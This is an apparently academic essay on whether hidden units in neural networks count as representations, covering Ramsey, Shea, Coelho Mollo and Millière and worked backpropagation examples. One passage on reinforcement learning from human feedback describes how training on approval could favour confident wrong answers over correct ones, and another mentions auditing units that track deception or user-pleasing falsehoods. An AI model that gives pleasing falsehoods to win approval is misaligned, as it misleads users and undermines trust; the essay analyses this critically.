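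Whether a hidden unit can respond to its inputs without covarying with a condition depends on the condition. If the condition is the state of the network's own inputs, h1 rarely does one without the other, because the inputs activate it through fixed weights and so it covaries with them as long as they vary. But suppose the inputs are connected to door sensors. If the sensors start switching on at random, h1 still responds to its inputs and still pushes the output on, but it no longer covaries with the state of the doors. Likewise, a unit in an image classifier responds to patterns of pixels, and it covaries with horses only because of how horses look and how people take photographs.

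This doesn't fully refute the wrong-function argument, because step 4 doesn't depend on the 2003 claim. Even if a correlation explains why a part is there, it doesn't follow that the part's job is to inform, and Ramsey can still use the gardener's tree to argue this.

### Who has to be informed?

An informer needs something to inform, so what would it take for a flagellum, or a network's output unit, to be informed? If the flagellum or output unit has to discover something, as a person discovers the time from a sundial, then it has to understand what it receives. Nothing inside a bacterium understands anything, and Ramsey himself rules out explanations that rely on an inner reader. No part of any mechanism could meet a requirement that only an inner reader could satisfy, so the failure of hidden units to meet it shows nothing about them in particular.

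A weaker standard would be that one part informs another about a condition if the second part's activity depends on the first and succeeds because the first correlates with the condition. By this standard, magnetosomes inform the flagella, and h1 informs the output unit about the doors. Ramsey could object that this is still causal mediation, only with success added, but he would then have to say what more informing requires, short of understanding.

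Salay argues that nothing could justify calling neurons detectors, and her argument would apply just as well to hidden units. Some concepts, she says, apply to a thing mainly because of its own features. An atom with one proton, for example, is hydrogen wherever it is. Other concepts apply because of a thing's role in a larger system, so an ant is a worker only in relation to a colony. "Detector" is a concept of this second sort. A magnetised rod attracts metal, but it is a metal detector only where somebody uses it as one. In her view, explaining a person's ability to represent things by pointing to neurons that detect them is like pointing to a car's engine and saying that the acceleration is happening there. The whole car accelerates, and the engine contributes to this along with the wheels and the friction of the road.

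She anticipates the reply that a neuron could be a detector in the context of the brain around it. The surrounding network would then have to be able to use the information that the neuron carries. But she argues that being able to use information already amounts to being able to represent, so the explanation is circular, because the detectors were supposed to explain that ability.

The distinction between concepts doesn't establish Salay's conclusion on its own. An ant owes its status as a worker to the colony, but it really is a worker, and its work helps explain how the colony survives. A neuron could owe its status as a detector to the brain in the same way. So her conclusion depends on the explanation being circular, which it is only if using information requires the same ability we set out to explain. A good analysis in Cummins's sense avoids this by ending in simpler abilities, and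 the output unit only does a little arithmetic with h1. If that counts as using information, the explanation isn't circular. Salay would presumably say that it doesn't count, but then she faces the same question as Ramsey about what lies between reacting and understanding.

She sees her conclusion as liberating, and ends with the example of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. He and his colleagues spent more than ten years trying to interpret each spatial pattern of brain activity as representing an odour, before he decided that the concept of representation had been misleading them. His experience is a reason to take alternatives seriously, but one laboratory's work on one sense can't show that the concept fails everywhere.

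### Toy cars, fruit flies and thermostats

Ramsey does describe something between reacting and understanding. He thinks an internal model can guide a system without anyone interpreting it. Philosophers call such models *structural representations*, because the relations between their parts mirror relations between things in the world. His example is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels. This keeps the car on an S-shaped road because the groove's shape matches the road's, even though nothing in the car understands the groove.

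Morgan argues that receptors do the same thing in less detail. He relies on the psychologist Randy Gallistel's definition, on which an internal system represents an external one if three conditions hold. First, there is a homomorphism between the two, which is a structure-preserving mapping that may group several external states together. Second, the external system sustains the mapping by influencing the internal one. Third, the organism uses the internal system to guide its behaviour towards the external one.

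Fruit flies have neurons that respond to temperature and help them avoid extreme heat. Higher temperatures produce more activity, so the activity levels are ordered the same way as the temperatures, and all three conditions hold. Receptors with only two states also have mappings, though very coarse ones, just as a car's oil light is a measuring instrument even though it distinguishes fewer states than the fuel gauge.

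By this reasoning h1 preserves some structure as well. Let $n$ be the number of inputs that are on and $h(n)$ the resulting activation of h1, so that $h(0)=0$ and $h(1)=h(2)=1$. Then

$$m \le n \;\Rightarrow\; h(m) \le h(n)$$

The mapping keeps the order of the numbers but loses the difference between one and two.

A structural representation, in turn, needs the kind of link to the world that a receptor has. Most animals have an internal clock that daylight keeps in step with the 24-hour cycle of day and night. One species of Somalian cavefish has evolved in darkness for millions of years, and its clock now has a period of 47 hours. The clock still regulates the fish's metabolism, but it doesn't respond to the day-night cycle, so it doesn't represent that cycle on either Gallistel's or Dretske's account.

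If receptors and structural representations are the same kind of thing, the gardener's tree counts against both. The length of its shadow also maps onto the height of the sun, and the gardener uses this mapping to get shade. Ramsey might answer that a structural representation has to guide behaviour towards the thing it mirrors, and that the gardener isn't doing anything about the sun. Morgan replies that Dretske already requires this of indicators, which have to help produce movements whose success depends on the thing they indicate. So the tree is no counterexample to Dretske either.

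Ramsey responds that examples like oil lights are misleading. An oil light informs a driver, and without the driver it is just a cause with an effect, whereas even a mindless car can exploit the shape of a groove. Morgan doesn't see why a mindless system could exploit a complicated correspondence but not a simple one. Ramsey could perhaps reply that the groove's shape explains the car's path, while any two distinguishable states would serve in a two-state receptor. This difference makes single on-off units look like weaker candidates for representations than maps. But it is a matter of degree, and the flies' neurons, whose activity rises with temperature, fall in between.

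It also leaves open that a whole hidden layer might do better than a single unit. According to Morgan, several of Ramsey's critics have replied that in a trained classifier, the distances between patterns of hidden activity reflect similarities between the categories it has learned to distinguish. The separate groups of patterns for vowels and consonants in NETtalk would be a simple case. Morgan thinks Ramsey would say that such relations are merely latent in the network. They would have to affect what the network does to be comparable to the groove, and a diagram of the distances doesn't show whether they do.

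Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, also thinks that receptors can do everything that structural representations do, but draws the opposite conclusion, that structural representations fail the job description challenge just as receptors do. He considers receptors mere causal mediators, and he argues that some of them satisfy even Paweł Gładziejewski's definition of structural representation, the most demanding he knows of.

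The argument needs the premise that receptors aren't representations, and Facchin defends it by pointing out what follows if they are. A thermostat contains a strip of two metals, which engineers put there because it bends with the temperature. If hidden units represent things because they have the function of indicating them, then the strip is also a representation, as is the light-sensitive cell in a smoke detector. Facchin finds this clearly mistaken, because the notion of representation would lose its connection with psychology, and applying it to a thermostat would tell us nothing we didn't know from the physics. He compares calling the strip a representation to calling a battery a representation of how much longer a device can run. The description is redundant, and it could lead researchers to ask how the battery encodes its content when they should be asking how it stores energy.

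The strength of this argument depends on how absurd one finds the idea that thermostats represent. The battery comparison helps less than it might, because the thermostat's strip is there to make the heating depend on the temperature, whereas nobody puts a battery in a device to make something else depend on its remaining charge. Facchin's support also creates a problem for Ramsey. If structural representations fail the test too, Ramsey loses his main example of how a part without a reader could pass it. The failure of hidden units also matters less the more other kinds of state fail.

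### Representing only in organisms

One could try to keep the representations in brains and exclude thermostats by considering what kind of system a state belongs to. *Representation Re-construed* counts receptors as representations only in things that we see as organisms. A receptor in such a system can count as a representation even if carrying information isn't why it is there. The proposal therefore doesn't rely on the principle that Ramsey rejects, and step 4 of the wrong-function argument doesn't apply to it.

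The paper also gives a reason to talk this way. When an edge-detecting cell fires to identify a boundary, it also consumes glucose. Calling the cell a representation of edges picks out which of these two descriptions connects it with the animal's goals. An error is then a malfunction of a mechanism for behaviour, so a frog's visual system can misrepresent things but its circulatory system can't.

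This view has odd consequences for artificial networks. The paper treats a connectionist network as a formal object that researchers presume to resemble a mechanism in a living thing, so its hidden units would count as representations only because of that presumed resemblance. That suits a model of the frog's visual system, but an image classifier on a server doesn't model any animal. If engineers installed the same classifier in a robot that looked for horses, people would more readily see goals and behaviour, and its units would become better candidates for representations even though its weights hadn't changed. A chatbot that talks about its plans would qualify more easily than either. An auditor who wants to know whether some unit represents deception needs a criterion that doesn't depend on how willing we are to see the model as an organism.

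The wrong-function argument was about which states really are representations, but the paper leaves that question to some further theory. The proposal explains why neuroscientists are comfortable ignoring the argument, but not what is wrong with it.

### Explaining success

In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga defends detectors more directly by arguing that they play the explanatory role of representations. One of his examples is a cricket that escapes from bats. Some of its auditory receptors respond mainly to high frequencies, including the ultrasound that bats emit. These receptors excite a neuron called AN2, and when AN2 fires, the cricket steers away. Experiments suggest that this firing is necessary and sufficient for the steering.

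Part of Artiga's case uses a kind of representation that Ramsey accepts as genuine. An adding machine can't handle numbers, which are abstract, so it handles symbols that stand for them. To understand why each part of the machine does what it does, we have to treat the states that pass between the parts as standing for the numbers in the calculation. Ramsey calls such states *input-output representations*. Artiga argues that, in the same way, we can understand how the cricket avoids bats only if we take the receptors' activity to stand for ultrasound and AN2's activity to stand for bats.

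He considers the objection that an adding machine's final output is itself a representation, while the cricket's is a movement. He sees no reason to restrict intermediate representations to systems whose final outputs are representations. Many artificial networks would meet this restriction anyway, because their outputs are labels or words that people read. The exclusive-or network also divides its task as an adding machine might, with the output unit combining the answers from h1 and h2. On this view, there is a stronger case that h1 represents something as an intermediate result than as a receptor.

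Ramsey would need to resist this, and one of his own examples makes that hard. Artiga quotes him as saying that a theory of how vision extracts shape from shading is about converting representations of shading into representations of shape. In 1988 Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network to extract shape from shading. According to Morgan, some of its units responded much like the supposed edge and line detectors of the visual cortex, but an analysis of their role in the network suggested that they served to extract curvature. This supports Ramsey's view that what a unit responds to doesn't settle what its function is. But extracting curvature looks like a representational function. Ramsey's best reply may be that many hidden units don't compute any identifiable intermediate result, in which case the comparison with the adding machine doesn't extend to them.

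Artiga also argues that treating detectors as representations leads to discoveries. Researchers who assumed that AN2 represents something asked which feature of its activity was the vehicle. They found that bursts of firing, not isolated spikes, reliably signal where the sound comes from. This is a useful contrast to Freeman's experience. But someone who thought of AN2 as a relay could have asked which firing pattern makes the cricket turn, and the same bursts predict that too.

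Ganson's test for telling representations from mere mediators is to change what a state correlates with, leave its causes and effects alone, and see whether anything worth explaining has changed. Some predators avoid brightly coloured frogs by instinct, because a poisonous one could kill them before they had a chance to learn. Suppose that 90 of every 100 bright frogs in a forest are poisonous and the rest are harmless mimics. Then 90% of the predators' retreats are justified. If the proportions reverse, the predators' eyes and muscles work as before, but only 10% of the retreats are justified. The information that the visual state carries about poison therefore explains why retreating is a good policy, but not why a predator retreats on a given occasion.

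The test also distinguishes mediating from informing without requiring an inner reader. Plants have some proteins that use light as energy and others, called photoreceptors, that use it as a sign of something else, such as the season. The gardener who wants shade is like a plant using light for energy, and the person with the sundial is like a plant using light to time its flowering. A part informs if the system benefits from the part's correlation with something beyond what activates it. The unit h1 passes this test when its inputs come from door sensors, and so does a classifier's unit that responds to pixels and correlates with horses.

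Ganson also wants to include reflexes like the narrowing of the pupil in bright light. The light that triggers this reflex is also the condition that matters, so we can't change the correlation without changing the cause. He includes these reflexes because, like other signalling systems, they have a sender that produces a signal and a receiver that acts on it. That is a reason to group them together, but it isn't evidence that information plays any role in the reflexes, and Ramsey's description of them as causal mediation seems complete.

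The firing pin is also harder to exclude than Ganson suggests. He says that the pin is just a link between the trigger and the shot, and that its purpose doesn't include carrying information about the surroundings. But suppose a gun's trigger starts to catch on clothing. The pin still moves when the trigger does, and the gun still fires when the pin moves, but the shots no longer coincide with anyone's decision to shoot. The pin's correlation with those decisions seems to explain why guns normally go off at the right time. One can avoid this result by saying that a gun's purpose is only to fire when the trigger moves, but one could equally say that a classifier's purpose is only to turn pixels into labels, and then the test would find no role for information in its hidden units.

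Another limit, which Ganson acknowledges, is that the test shows that information is useful to the system now, but not why the system acquired the state. He assumes that selection recruited sensory states for the information they carry. On a historical view of functions, Ramsey's 2003 article disputes this assumption. The magnetosomes suggest that it is often reasonable, since selection works through success and success depended on the correlation. To check whether it holds for a particular hidden unit, someone would have to look at how the unit got its weights.

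According to Ganson, Ramsey allows that a receptor's signal functions as a representation when the information it carries is relevant to the behaviour it produces, and he thinks this happens when the signal plays a role in learning or inference. Hidden units get their weights from a process called learning. If that process adjusts the weights because of what the units correlate with, at least some hidden units may satisfy Ramsey's condition.

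## Can training give a hidden unit the function of carrying information?

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains most networks, makes small changes to the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the outputs the trainer wants. How the training program calculates these changes determines whether they depend on what the hidden units correlate with.

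### How backpropagation changes a weight

The usual method is *backpropagation*, which starts from the errors at the outputs and works backwards through the layers. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, let $z_j$ be the weighted sum that unit $j$ receives, and let $h_j = f(z_j)$ be its activation. For each training example, the program does four things:

1. **Run the network.** It computes every activation, ending with the outputs $y_k$.
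2. **Compare the outputs with the targets.** If the loss is half the squared difference between target $t_k$ and output $y_k$, the error signal of output unit $k$ is $\delta_k = f'(z_k)\,(t_k - y_k)$. The slope $f'(z_k)$ is the rate at which the unit's activation changes as its weighted sum changes.
3. **Pass the error signals back.** The error signal of hidden unit $j$ is the slope of its activation function times the weighted sum of the error signals of the units it feeds:

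$$\delta_j = f'(z_j)\sum_k w_{jk}\,\delta_k$$

4. **Change the weights.** Each weight changes by $\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,\delta_j\,h_i$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the steps.

The formula for hidden units follows each unit's effects. If a unit's weighted sum rises slightly, its activation rises by the slope times that amount, and each unit it feeds receives this rise multiplied by the connecting weight. Suppose a hidden unit has a slope of 0.25 and feeds two outputs, one through a weight of 2 and the other through a weight of −1, and their error signals are 0.3 and 0.1. Its own error signal is 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.125. Because this is positive, the loss would fall if the unit were more active. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight from an input with activation 1 would grow by 0.0125. (The threshold units of the exclusive-or network couldn't learn this way, because their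 activation is flat on both sides of the threshold. Trainers use functions that slope.)

No term in these formulas measures information. The program uses the activations, weights, slopes and errors for the current example, and never estimates how often a unit is on when a horse is present. Language models usually minimise a loss that comes from information theory, but that loss compares outputs with targets and doesn't measure what a hidden unit carries. The statistics of the data still affect the weights, because over many examples a weight changes by the sum of the products $\delta_j h_i$, and that sum depends on whether the sending unit tends to be active when the receiving unit's error signal is positive.

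### Two units that carry information about an object

Suppose an output unit has to report whether some object O is in view. Its target $t$ is +1 when O is present and −1 when O is absent, and the two cases are equally common. The output is linear, so it is just $wh$, the activation of one hidden unit times a weight, and its slope is 1. If $w$ starts at 0, the output starts at 0 too, and the first error is simply $t$. The mean first update is therefore

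$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta w] = \eta\,\mathbb{E}[t\,h]$$

Hidden unit A is on (1) in 90% of the cases where O is present and in 10% of the others, and is otherwise off (0). Learning A's state reduces the uncertainty about O from 1 bit to 0.469, so A carries 0.531 bits of information about O. The average of $t$ times $h$ is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4, so the weight starts to grow.

Hidden unit B is 0 when O is present, and is +1 or −1 at random when O is absent. Anyone who knows B's activation knows whether O is present, so B carries the full bit. But the average of $t$ times $h$ is zero, because the product is zero when O is present, and the positive and negative products cancel out when O is absent.

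After the first step, the mean update becomes $\eta(\mathbb{E}[t\,h] - w\,\mathbb{E}[h^2])$, and $\mathbb{E}[h^2]$ is 0.5 for both units. A's weight therefore rises towards 0.8, while B's weight fluctuates with individual examples but stays at zero on average. Training connects A, but not B, to the output, although B carries nearly twice as much information.

B carries information about O in a format that a linear output can't use. Another unit could compute the absolute value of B, which would be 1 when O is absent and 0 when O is present, and the output could use that value.

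| Unit | Bits about O | Average of $t \times h$ | Weight after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.531 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute value of B | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |

Training can also change A's incoming weights in ways that tend to make A a better indicator of O. Suppose A has a steep activation function that still has some slope, and its outgoing weight has reached 0.8. If O is present and A is nearly off, the output is too low and A receives a positive error signal, so its weights from the active inputs grow. If O is absent and A is on, the signal is negative and those weights shrink. A's incoming weights don't change while its outgoing weight is zero, because its error signal is then also zero.

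### What each side can make of A and B

Ramsey asked for a reason to believe that a connection exists because of the information a part carries. Changing the training data provides one. Suppose A turns on when it detects a red patch, and 90% of the cases with O contain a red patch, compared with 10% of the cases without O. If we change the data so that half the cases of each kind contain one, red patches are as common overall as before, A responds to them just as reliably, and any given weight would have the same effect on the output. But the average of $t$ times $h$ is now zero, so the weight no longer grows. A's covariation with O, rather than its reliable response to red patches, therefore explains why A is wired in. In Dretske's terms, the covariation is a structuring cause of the connection.

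A critic can point out that the explanation uses an average product, not a number of bits. The two are related when the targets are balanced, because a unit that carries no information about O then has an average product of zero. In that case, carrying information is necessary for the average first step to connect the unit, though B shows that it isn't sufficient. With unbalanced targets, it isn't necessary either. If O is present in 90% of the examples, a unit that is always on carries zero bits but has an average product of 0.8 and acquires a strong connection. Its only effect is to raise the network's default answer, and most networks have an adjustable constant for this purpose. A weight's growth is therefore weak evidence that the sending unit carries information.

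The critic can add that each update had its own cause, a particular activation multiplied by a particular error, and that the covariation only summarizes a long list of such causes. It is still true that the connection would not have formed if the list had lacked the covariation. Ramsey's 2003 claim that information had nothing to do with why a part is there would therefore be false of A.

His distinction between a mediator and an informer still holds, since the reason for A's connection might differ from A's function. To settle whether they differ, a defender needs an account of how learning creates functions.

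### Functions of the whole system

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) bases representation on *task functions*. These are outcomes that a system produces robustly, and produces because of their past consequences or because someone designed it to.

An outcome is robust if the system produces it across a range of inputs and relevant external conditions. Learning stabilises an outcome when producing it has helped make the system disposed to produce it again. Natural selection can also stabilise an outcome, as can the outcome's contribution to an individual organism's survival.

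Shea's definition probably covers gradient descent, even though gradient descent never tries out two weights and keeps the better one, which makes it less like natural selection than trial-and-error learning is. He counts cases where an outcome close to the target, or the bad effect of missing it, makes the system more likely to hit the target later. A network that outputs 0.6 when the target is 1, and whose weights then change to bring the output closer, seems to fit.

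The functions belong to the whole system, and a unit gets its content because its correlations help explain how the system achieves an outcome that is one of those functions. Shea illustrates this with a machine that moves along a line and needs to recharge. It has an internal setting for where to stop, a register that correlates with its position, and another that correlates with its distance from the stopping place. The setting changes at random until the machine happens to stop at a charger. After that, the setting stays the same, and the machine returns to the charger from various starting points, even if someone pushes it off course. If noise in the position register makes the machine stop short, the register has misrepresented the machine's position.

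The wrong-function argument requires the hidden unit itself to have the job of informing. On Shea's account, a defender of hidden units doesn't have to show this. The machine has the job of reaching the charger, and the position register represents because its correlation with the machine's position helps the machine get there. Ramsey can still say that the register only mediates between the machine's position and its wheels. But Shea's robustness requirement lets him exclude the firing pin. The pin's movement matches the trigger's, and the shot matches the pin's, so there is no variety of inputs leading to a single distant outcome. An image classifier that outputs "horse" for horses seen from the front, from the side and in poor light does better, provided these count as different inputs and not as slight variations on one.

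Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, applies a related theory to NETtalk. Before training, its hidden units already carried information about the letters, because the letters affected them through random weights. But the separate groups of patterns for vowels and consonants formed only during training. Training also set the later weights to use this difference in choosing sounds. He holds that training turned correlational information into representation. Nothing had to represent vowels beforehand, because the learning algorithm works on correlations alone.

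In his view, the new representations are groups of patterns across the whole hidden layer, and a single unit may represent nothing. He makes the same point about the inputs of a network that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell trained to classify colours. In one version, the network used 96 input units to receive 12 measurements of reflected light, each written as an eight-digit binary number. A 1 on one of those units has meaning only as a digit of the number that its group of eight units encodes. Training may therefore give a layer or a direction a role that no single unit has.

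### The world or the labels

A loss is calculated from targets, which can be wrong. Suppose a trainer has 200 photographs and wants a network to find Os. A labeler marks 100 as showing an O, but 10 of those show a lookalike. The other 100 show neither. Hidden unit C is on for both Os and lookalikes, while hidden unit D is on only for Os. D carries 0.993 bits of information about whether a photograph really shows an O, and C carries 0.758.

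With a linear output and targets of +1 and −1 taken from the labels, both weights grow at first. The average product is 0.5 for C and 0.45 for D. But C by itself can produce the right output for all 100 photographs labelled as Os, and D can't. Training therefore ends with a weight of 1 from C and 0 from D, keeping the unit that carries less information about the object the trainer cared about because that unit follows the labels exactly.

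One can conclude that C's function is to carry information about Os-or-lookalikes, or about what the labeller would call an O. But the trainer's intention suggests that C should carry information about Os, and that it fails when a lookalike turns it on. Shea treats the standard that generates the error signal as the one that counts. In NETtalk, the outputs represent speech sounds because the modellers interpreted them that way and used that interpretation to calculate the errors. This works well when the labels match the interpretation. But with 10 mislabelled photographs, the modeller's interpretation and the error signals give different standards.

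### What language models learn to do

Most language models are first trained to predict text, with words that people wrote as the only targets. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the internal states of such a model could be about anything outside language. They are updating a problem that Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 for programs that manipulate symbols. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, because every definition leads only to more symbols.

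They argue that a state refers to something in the world if it carries information about it and has the right history. They think the information condition is fairly easy to meet, because the world influences what people write, so patterns in their text carry information about the world. This information is indirect, but so is most people's information about enriched uranium, which they have only read or heard about.

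The history condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's *proximate* function, predicting the next piece of text, from the *ultimate* functions this serves, such as describing the world accurately. A model performs its proximate function correctly when it predicts the text, whether or not the text is true. If most of the training text on a subject repeats an error, a model that predicted the truth would have a higher loss than one that predicted the error.

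Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training, gives a language model a function that involves the world. People rank several of the model's answers to each prompt by norms such as truthfulness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and its predictions are the reward for further training. Since the rankings depend partly on the facts, Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the training gives the model an ultimate function of producing true statements, so that a false statement misrepresents. They add that the model needn't succeed often to have this function, just as a prey animal that flees from many false alarms still has states with the function of indicating predators.

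But the reward depends on the facts only through what people believe and what the second model predicts about their preferences. As with the mislabelled photographs, if the people who rank answers prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, training strengthens whatever produces confident wrong answers. Shea says that a child who learns to clap because a parent smiles has acquired behaviour whose function is to make the parent smile. By analogy, a model trained on human approval would have the function of winning approval, and of telling the truth only to the extent that truth made the difference to approval. Truth may make that difference for questions whose answers people can check, but not for others.

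In their later summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that an internal state meets the history condition if training kept it because the information it carries helped the system succeed. They also say, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough in some domains. Tracking the positions of the pieces helps a model predict legal moves in a board game, since legality depends on those positions. If the training games contain only legal moves, the moves the model is trained to predict never conflict with the board. Whether the function concerns the text or the world matters less as disagreements between text and fact become rarer.

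Adding other kinds of input doesn't remove the difficulty. A model that receives images may still learn only about patterns of pixels, and attaching a language model to a robot doesn't change what the language model's states were selected for. Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in models trained on images, language and movement together, because some of their states persist by helping to choose successful actions.

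Critics think the functions still come from people. In a comment on the summary, Wojciech Kryszak compares language models to a controller that keeps a machine at a set speed. Engineers tune the controller's internal states to guide successful behaviour, and he asks why a language model should be different. He leaves "carrying information" out of the comparison because he finds the concept too tricky. In both cases, a person judges the success. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer a similar worry by arguing that a state can really have a meaning even if it depended on people to acquire it, as with testimony about uranium. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) holds that human practice remains the source of any reference that language models have, while training turns the patterns of that practice into internal structures with causal effects. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*,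 agrees that the connection to the world is the kind of grounding that matters, but considers the problem unsolved.

Shea distinguishes two ways a state's content can depend on people's intentions. If a programmer simply intends a database entry to stand for a customer, that intention gives the entry its content directly. If an engineer designs a machine to achieve an outcome, the intention gives the machine a task function, and the contents of its states depend on how they help it achieve that outcome. The engineer's intention therefore leaves open which unit represents what. A trainer who writes a loss without knowing which hidden units will form is in the engineer's position. Shea sets design aside when he explains where meaning ultimately comes from, because designers already have meaningful thoughts, but an interpretability researcher doesn't need to explain the ultimate origin of meaning.

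### Functions without a history

Appealing to contribution functions avoids these questions about the past. Hacohen (2022), in *What Are Neural Representations?*, starts from the widely shared idea that a representation of something has the function of tracking it, and takes "function" in Cummins's sense. On this account, a neural component represents X, relative to an explanation of one of its system's capacities, if the component can track X and the explanation adequately accounts for the capacity partly by citing that ability.

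His example is the reflex that keeps our gaze steady when we turn our heads. Nerve fibres from the inner ear fire at a rate that correlates with head speed, and a standard explanation of the reflex says that they signal this speed. The firing rate also correlates with the flow of fluid in the ear's canals and with the bending of hair cells, and the reflex depends on these too. Hacohen thinks the causal facts alone don't determine which of the three is the content, and that the explanation determines this by citing head speed.

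He restricts the definition to neurons, but there is no obvious obstacle to extending it to artificial networks. A represents O relative to an explanation that cites A's ability to track Os to account for how the network reports them. A might represent red patches relative to an explanation of how the same network responds to colour. B represents nothing in the linear network, because no adequate explanation of the output could cite what B tracks. We can reach these verdicts without the training data.

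The drawback is that the content depends on what someone wants to explain. Hacohen accepts this but denies that it lets scientists assign functions as they please, since the component must actually have the ability and the explanation must work. This reply addresses the charge of arbitrariness but is less helpful to an auditor. Suppose that one adequate explanation of a chatbot cites a unit's ability to track false statements, and another cites its ability to track statements that users dislike. On Hacohen's view, both can be right in their own contexts. The auditor wants to know what the unit will do when a false statement pleases the user, and can't work that out from either label.

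Hacohen allows for mistakes by assigning the function to a type of component. If one person's nerve fibres don't track head speed, they fail to do what fibres of their type do in the explanation. This goes beyond Cummins's verdict on the heart with a hole in it, but it is awkward to apply to networks. Every copy of a trained network contains the same unit A, which activates in the same 10% of cases without O. A corrupted copy could malfunction by comparison with the others, but an intact copy that responds to a red ball is doing what they all do. To call that response a mistake, we have to compare the single activation with the tracking relation that the explanation cites.

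### Accidents, copies and leftovers

If functions come from history, two networks with identical weights can differ in what their units represent. Shea imagines that an earthquake in an engineer's workshop happens to assemble the machine that moves along a line. The machine stops at T, where there is a charger. If a random event then makes it stop elsewhere, Shea sees no basis for calling this a failure, because nothing has yet made T the right place to stop. Once the machine has recharged at T and so kept itself running, stopping elsewhere counts as a failure. He also compares two monkeys that lightning creates in a swamp. One reaches for grapes accurately, and the other always reaches 15 degrees too far to the right. At first neither is making a mistake, but feedback soon gives the accurate one's behaviour a function.

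On Shea's account, a randomly assembled classifier with fixed weights has no functions until someone adopts it for a purpose, because it doesn't learn and isn't an organism whose behaviour keeps it alive. On Hacohen's approach, its units could represent immediately. The disagreement is real, but chance is so unlikely to assemble a large working network that finding one is excellent evidence of training or design. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, says that one could loosen the tie between content and development, but that this would weaken the reasons for talking about content in the first place.

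An engineer who generates random networks until one works is using a kind of selection, but it selects whole networks rather than individual units. If the chosen network contains a useless unit like h3, that unit is kept along with h1. Backpropagation, by contrast, adjusts each weight according to that weight's effect on the loss. So selecting a network doesn't automatically give each of its units a selected function.

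Copies are less of a problem for a historical view. Engineers deploy a trained model by copying its weights, and they do so because of how the original performed. Shea allows a lineage to be the system that has a function, so the copies can share the original's functions. They also count as products of design.

Trained networks have some features that training did not select. If a hidden unit is off for every training example, its output is always zero, so the updates to its outgoing weights are also zero and those weights keep their random starting values. (Some training methods add a penalty that shrinks all weights, which would change this.) A new kind of photograph might later turn the unit on and alter the network's output. The unit would then carry information about the new photographs and affect what the network does, but neither would be its function. Someone using an account that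 infers functions from current causes and effects could easily mistake it for a unit like A.

A deployed network's weights usually stay fixed while its surroundings change. If manufacturers stop putting red patches on Os, A no longer carries information about them. On a historical view, A keeps its function but fails to perform it. On Hacohen's view, A tracked Os relative to an explanation of how the network used to work, and that tracking can't be part of an adequate explanation of what the network can do now. Users can also give an old system a new task. In Shea's example, someone uses a glow worm as a switch to turn on the heating at dusk, which gives it a function unrelated to any it evolved. If a shop used the classifier to count red labels, A's response to a red label without an O would be correct for the shop's purpose but wrong by the standard of its training.

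A few examples in a prompt can lead a language model to perform a new task, such as converting colour names into the numbers that screens use for colours, without any change to its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as learning and suggest that it gives the model functions that last only as long as the prompt does.

### When an activation is an error

If a lookalike activates unit C, whether that is a mistake depends on where the unit's function comes from, and sometimes on what was in the training data.

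| Source of the standard | Training labelled lookalikes as Os | Training contained no lookalikes | Same weights, assembled by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariation alone | no error | no error | no error |
| What the error signals selected for | no error | error, if the function concerns Os | no error |
| What the designer wanted | error | error | no error until someone adopts it |
| An explanation that cites tracking Os | error | error | error |

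The condition in the middle column is necessary because training without lookalikes never separated Os from things that look like Os. Selection favoured C's covariation with being an O and with looking like one equally, just as it favoured the magnetosomes' covariation with both magnetic north and deeper water while the two lay in the same direction. One could take C's function to be carrying information about the property it detects or about the one that mattered to the network's success, and the training record doesn't determine which is right.

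Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, in *Do retinal neurons also represent somatosensory inputs?*, argue that no amount of recording from neurons can settle such questions. Pressing on your closed eye makes cells in the retina respond, but neuroscientists treat this as a side effect rather than a representation of pressure, because they think the eye evolved for vision. A neuron that responds to both snakes and garden hoses is a harder case. If its role is to help the animal avoid danger, it misrepresents the hose, but if its role is to describe the scene, it may not.

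Studying behaviour isn't enough either. They imagine a sea creature whose receptors respond to both light and touch, and which moves towards whichever receptors are active. If its ancestors found food in well-lit water and gained nothing by moving towards a touch, we would have reason to call the receptors light receptors and treat their response to touch as a side effect. Biologists can only reconstruct that past, but a trainer who has kept the data and the code can remove the correlation between red patches and Os from the data, retrain the network from the same starting weights, and see whether A's connection still forms.

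## What can information explain that the causal facts leave out?

Suppose training can give a hidden unit the function of carrying information, for example about whether a photograph shows a horse. A critic could accept this and still think that the unit's causes and effects explain everything the network does, so that the unit's function adds nothing to the explanation.

### The redundancy objection

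Anyone who knows the thresholds and weights of the exclusive-or network can predict its output for all four inputs, and also what it would output if an experimenter forced h1 on or off. Learning that h1 has the function of carrying information about whether any input is on doesn't change any of these predictions. The same is true of a language model with billions of weights, although nobody could do the arithmetic by hand.

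Defenders of representation can't easily deny that a causal description of how a system's parts affect each other can leave out what those parts mean. Shea accepts that anyone who takes representations to be physical parts of the system must grant this. He thinks content explains something else.

The philosopher Frances Egan applies a version of the objection to neuroscience. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (Heemskerk, 2025) describes her argument and tries to answer it. For Egan, the core of an explanation is the mathematical function a mechanism computes. Some early stages of vision, for instance, compute a function that sharpens gradual changes in brightness. In her view, calling them edge detectors is a "gloss" that helps readers see why the research matters but adds nothing to the explanation.

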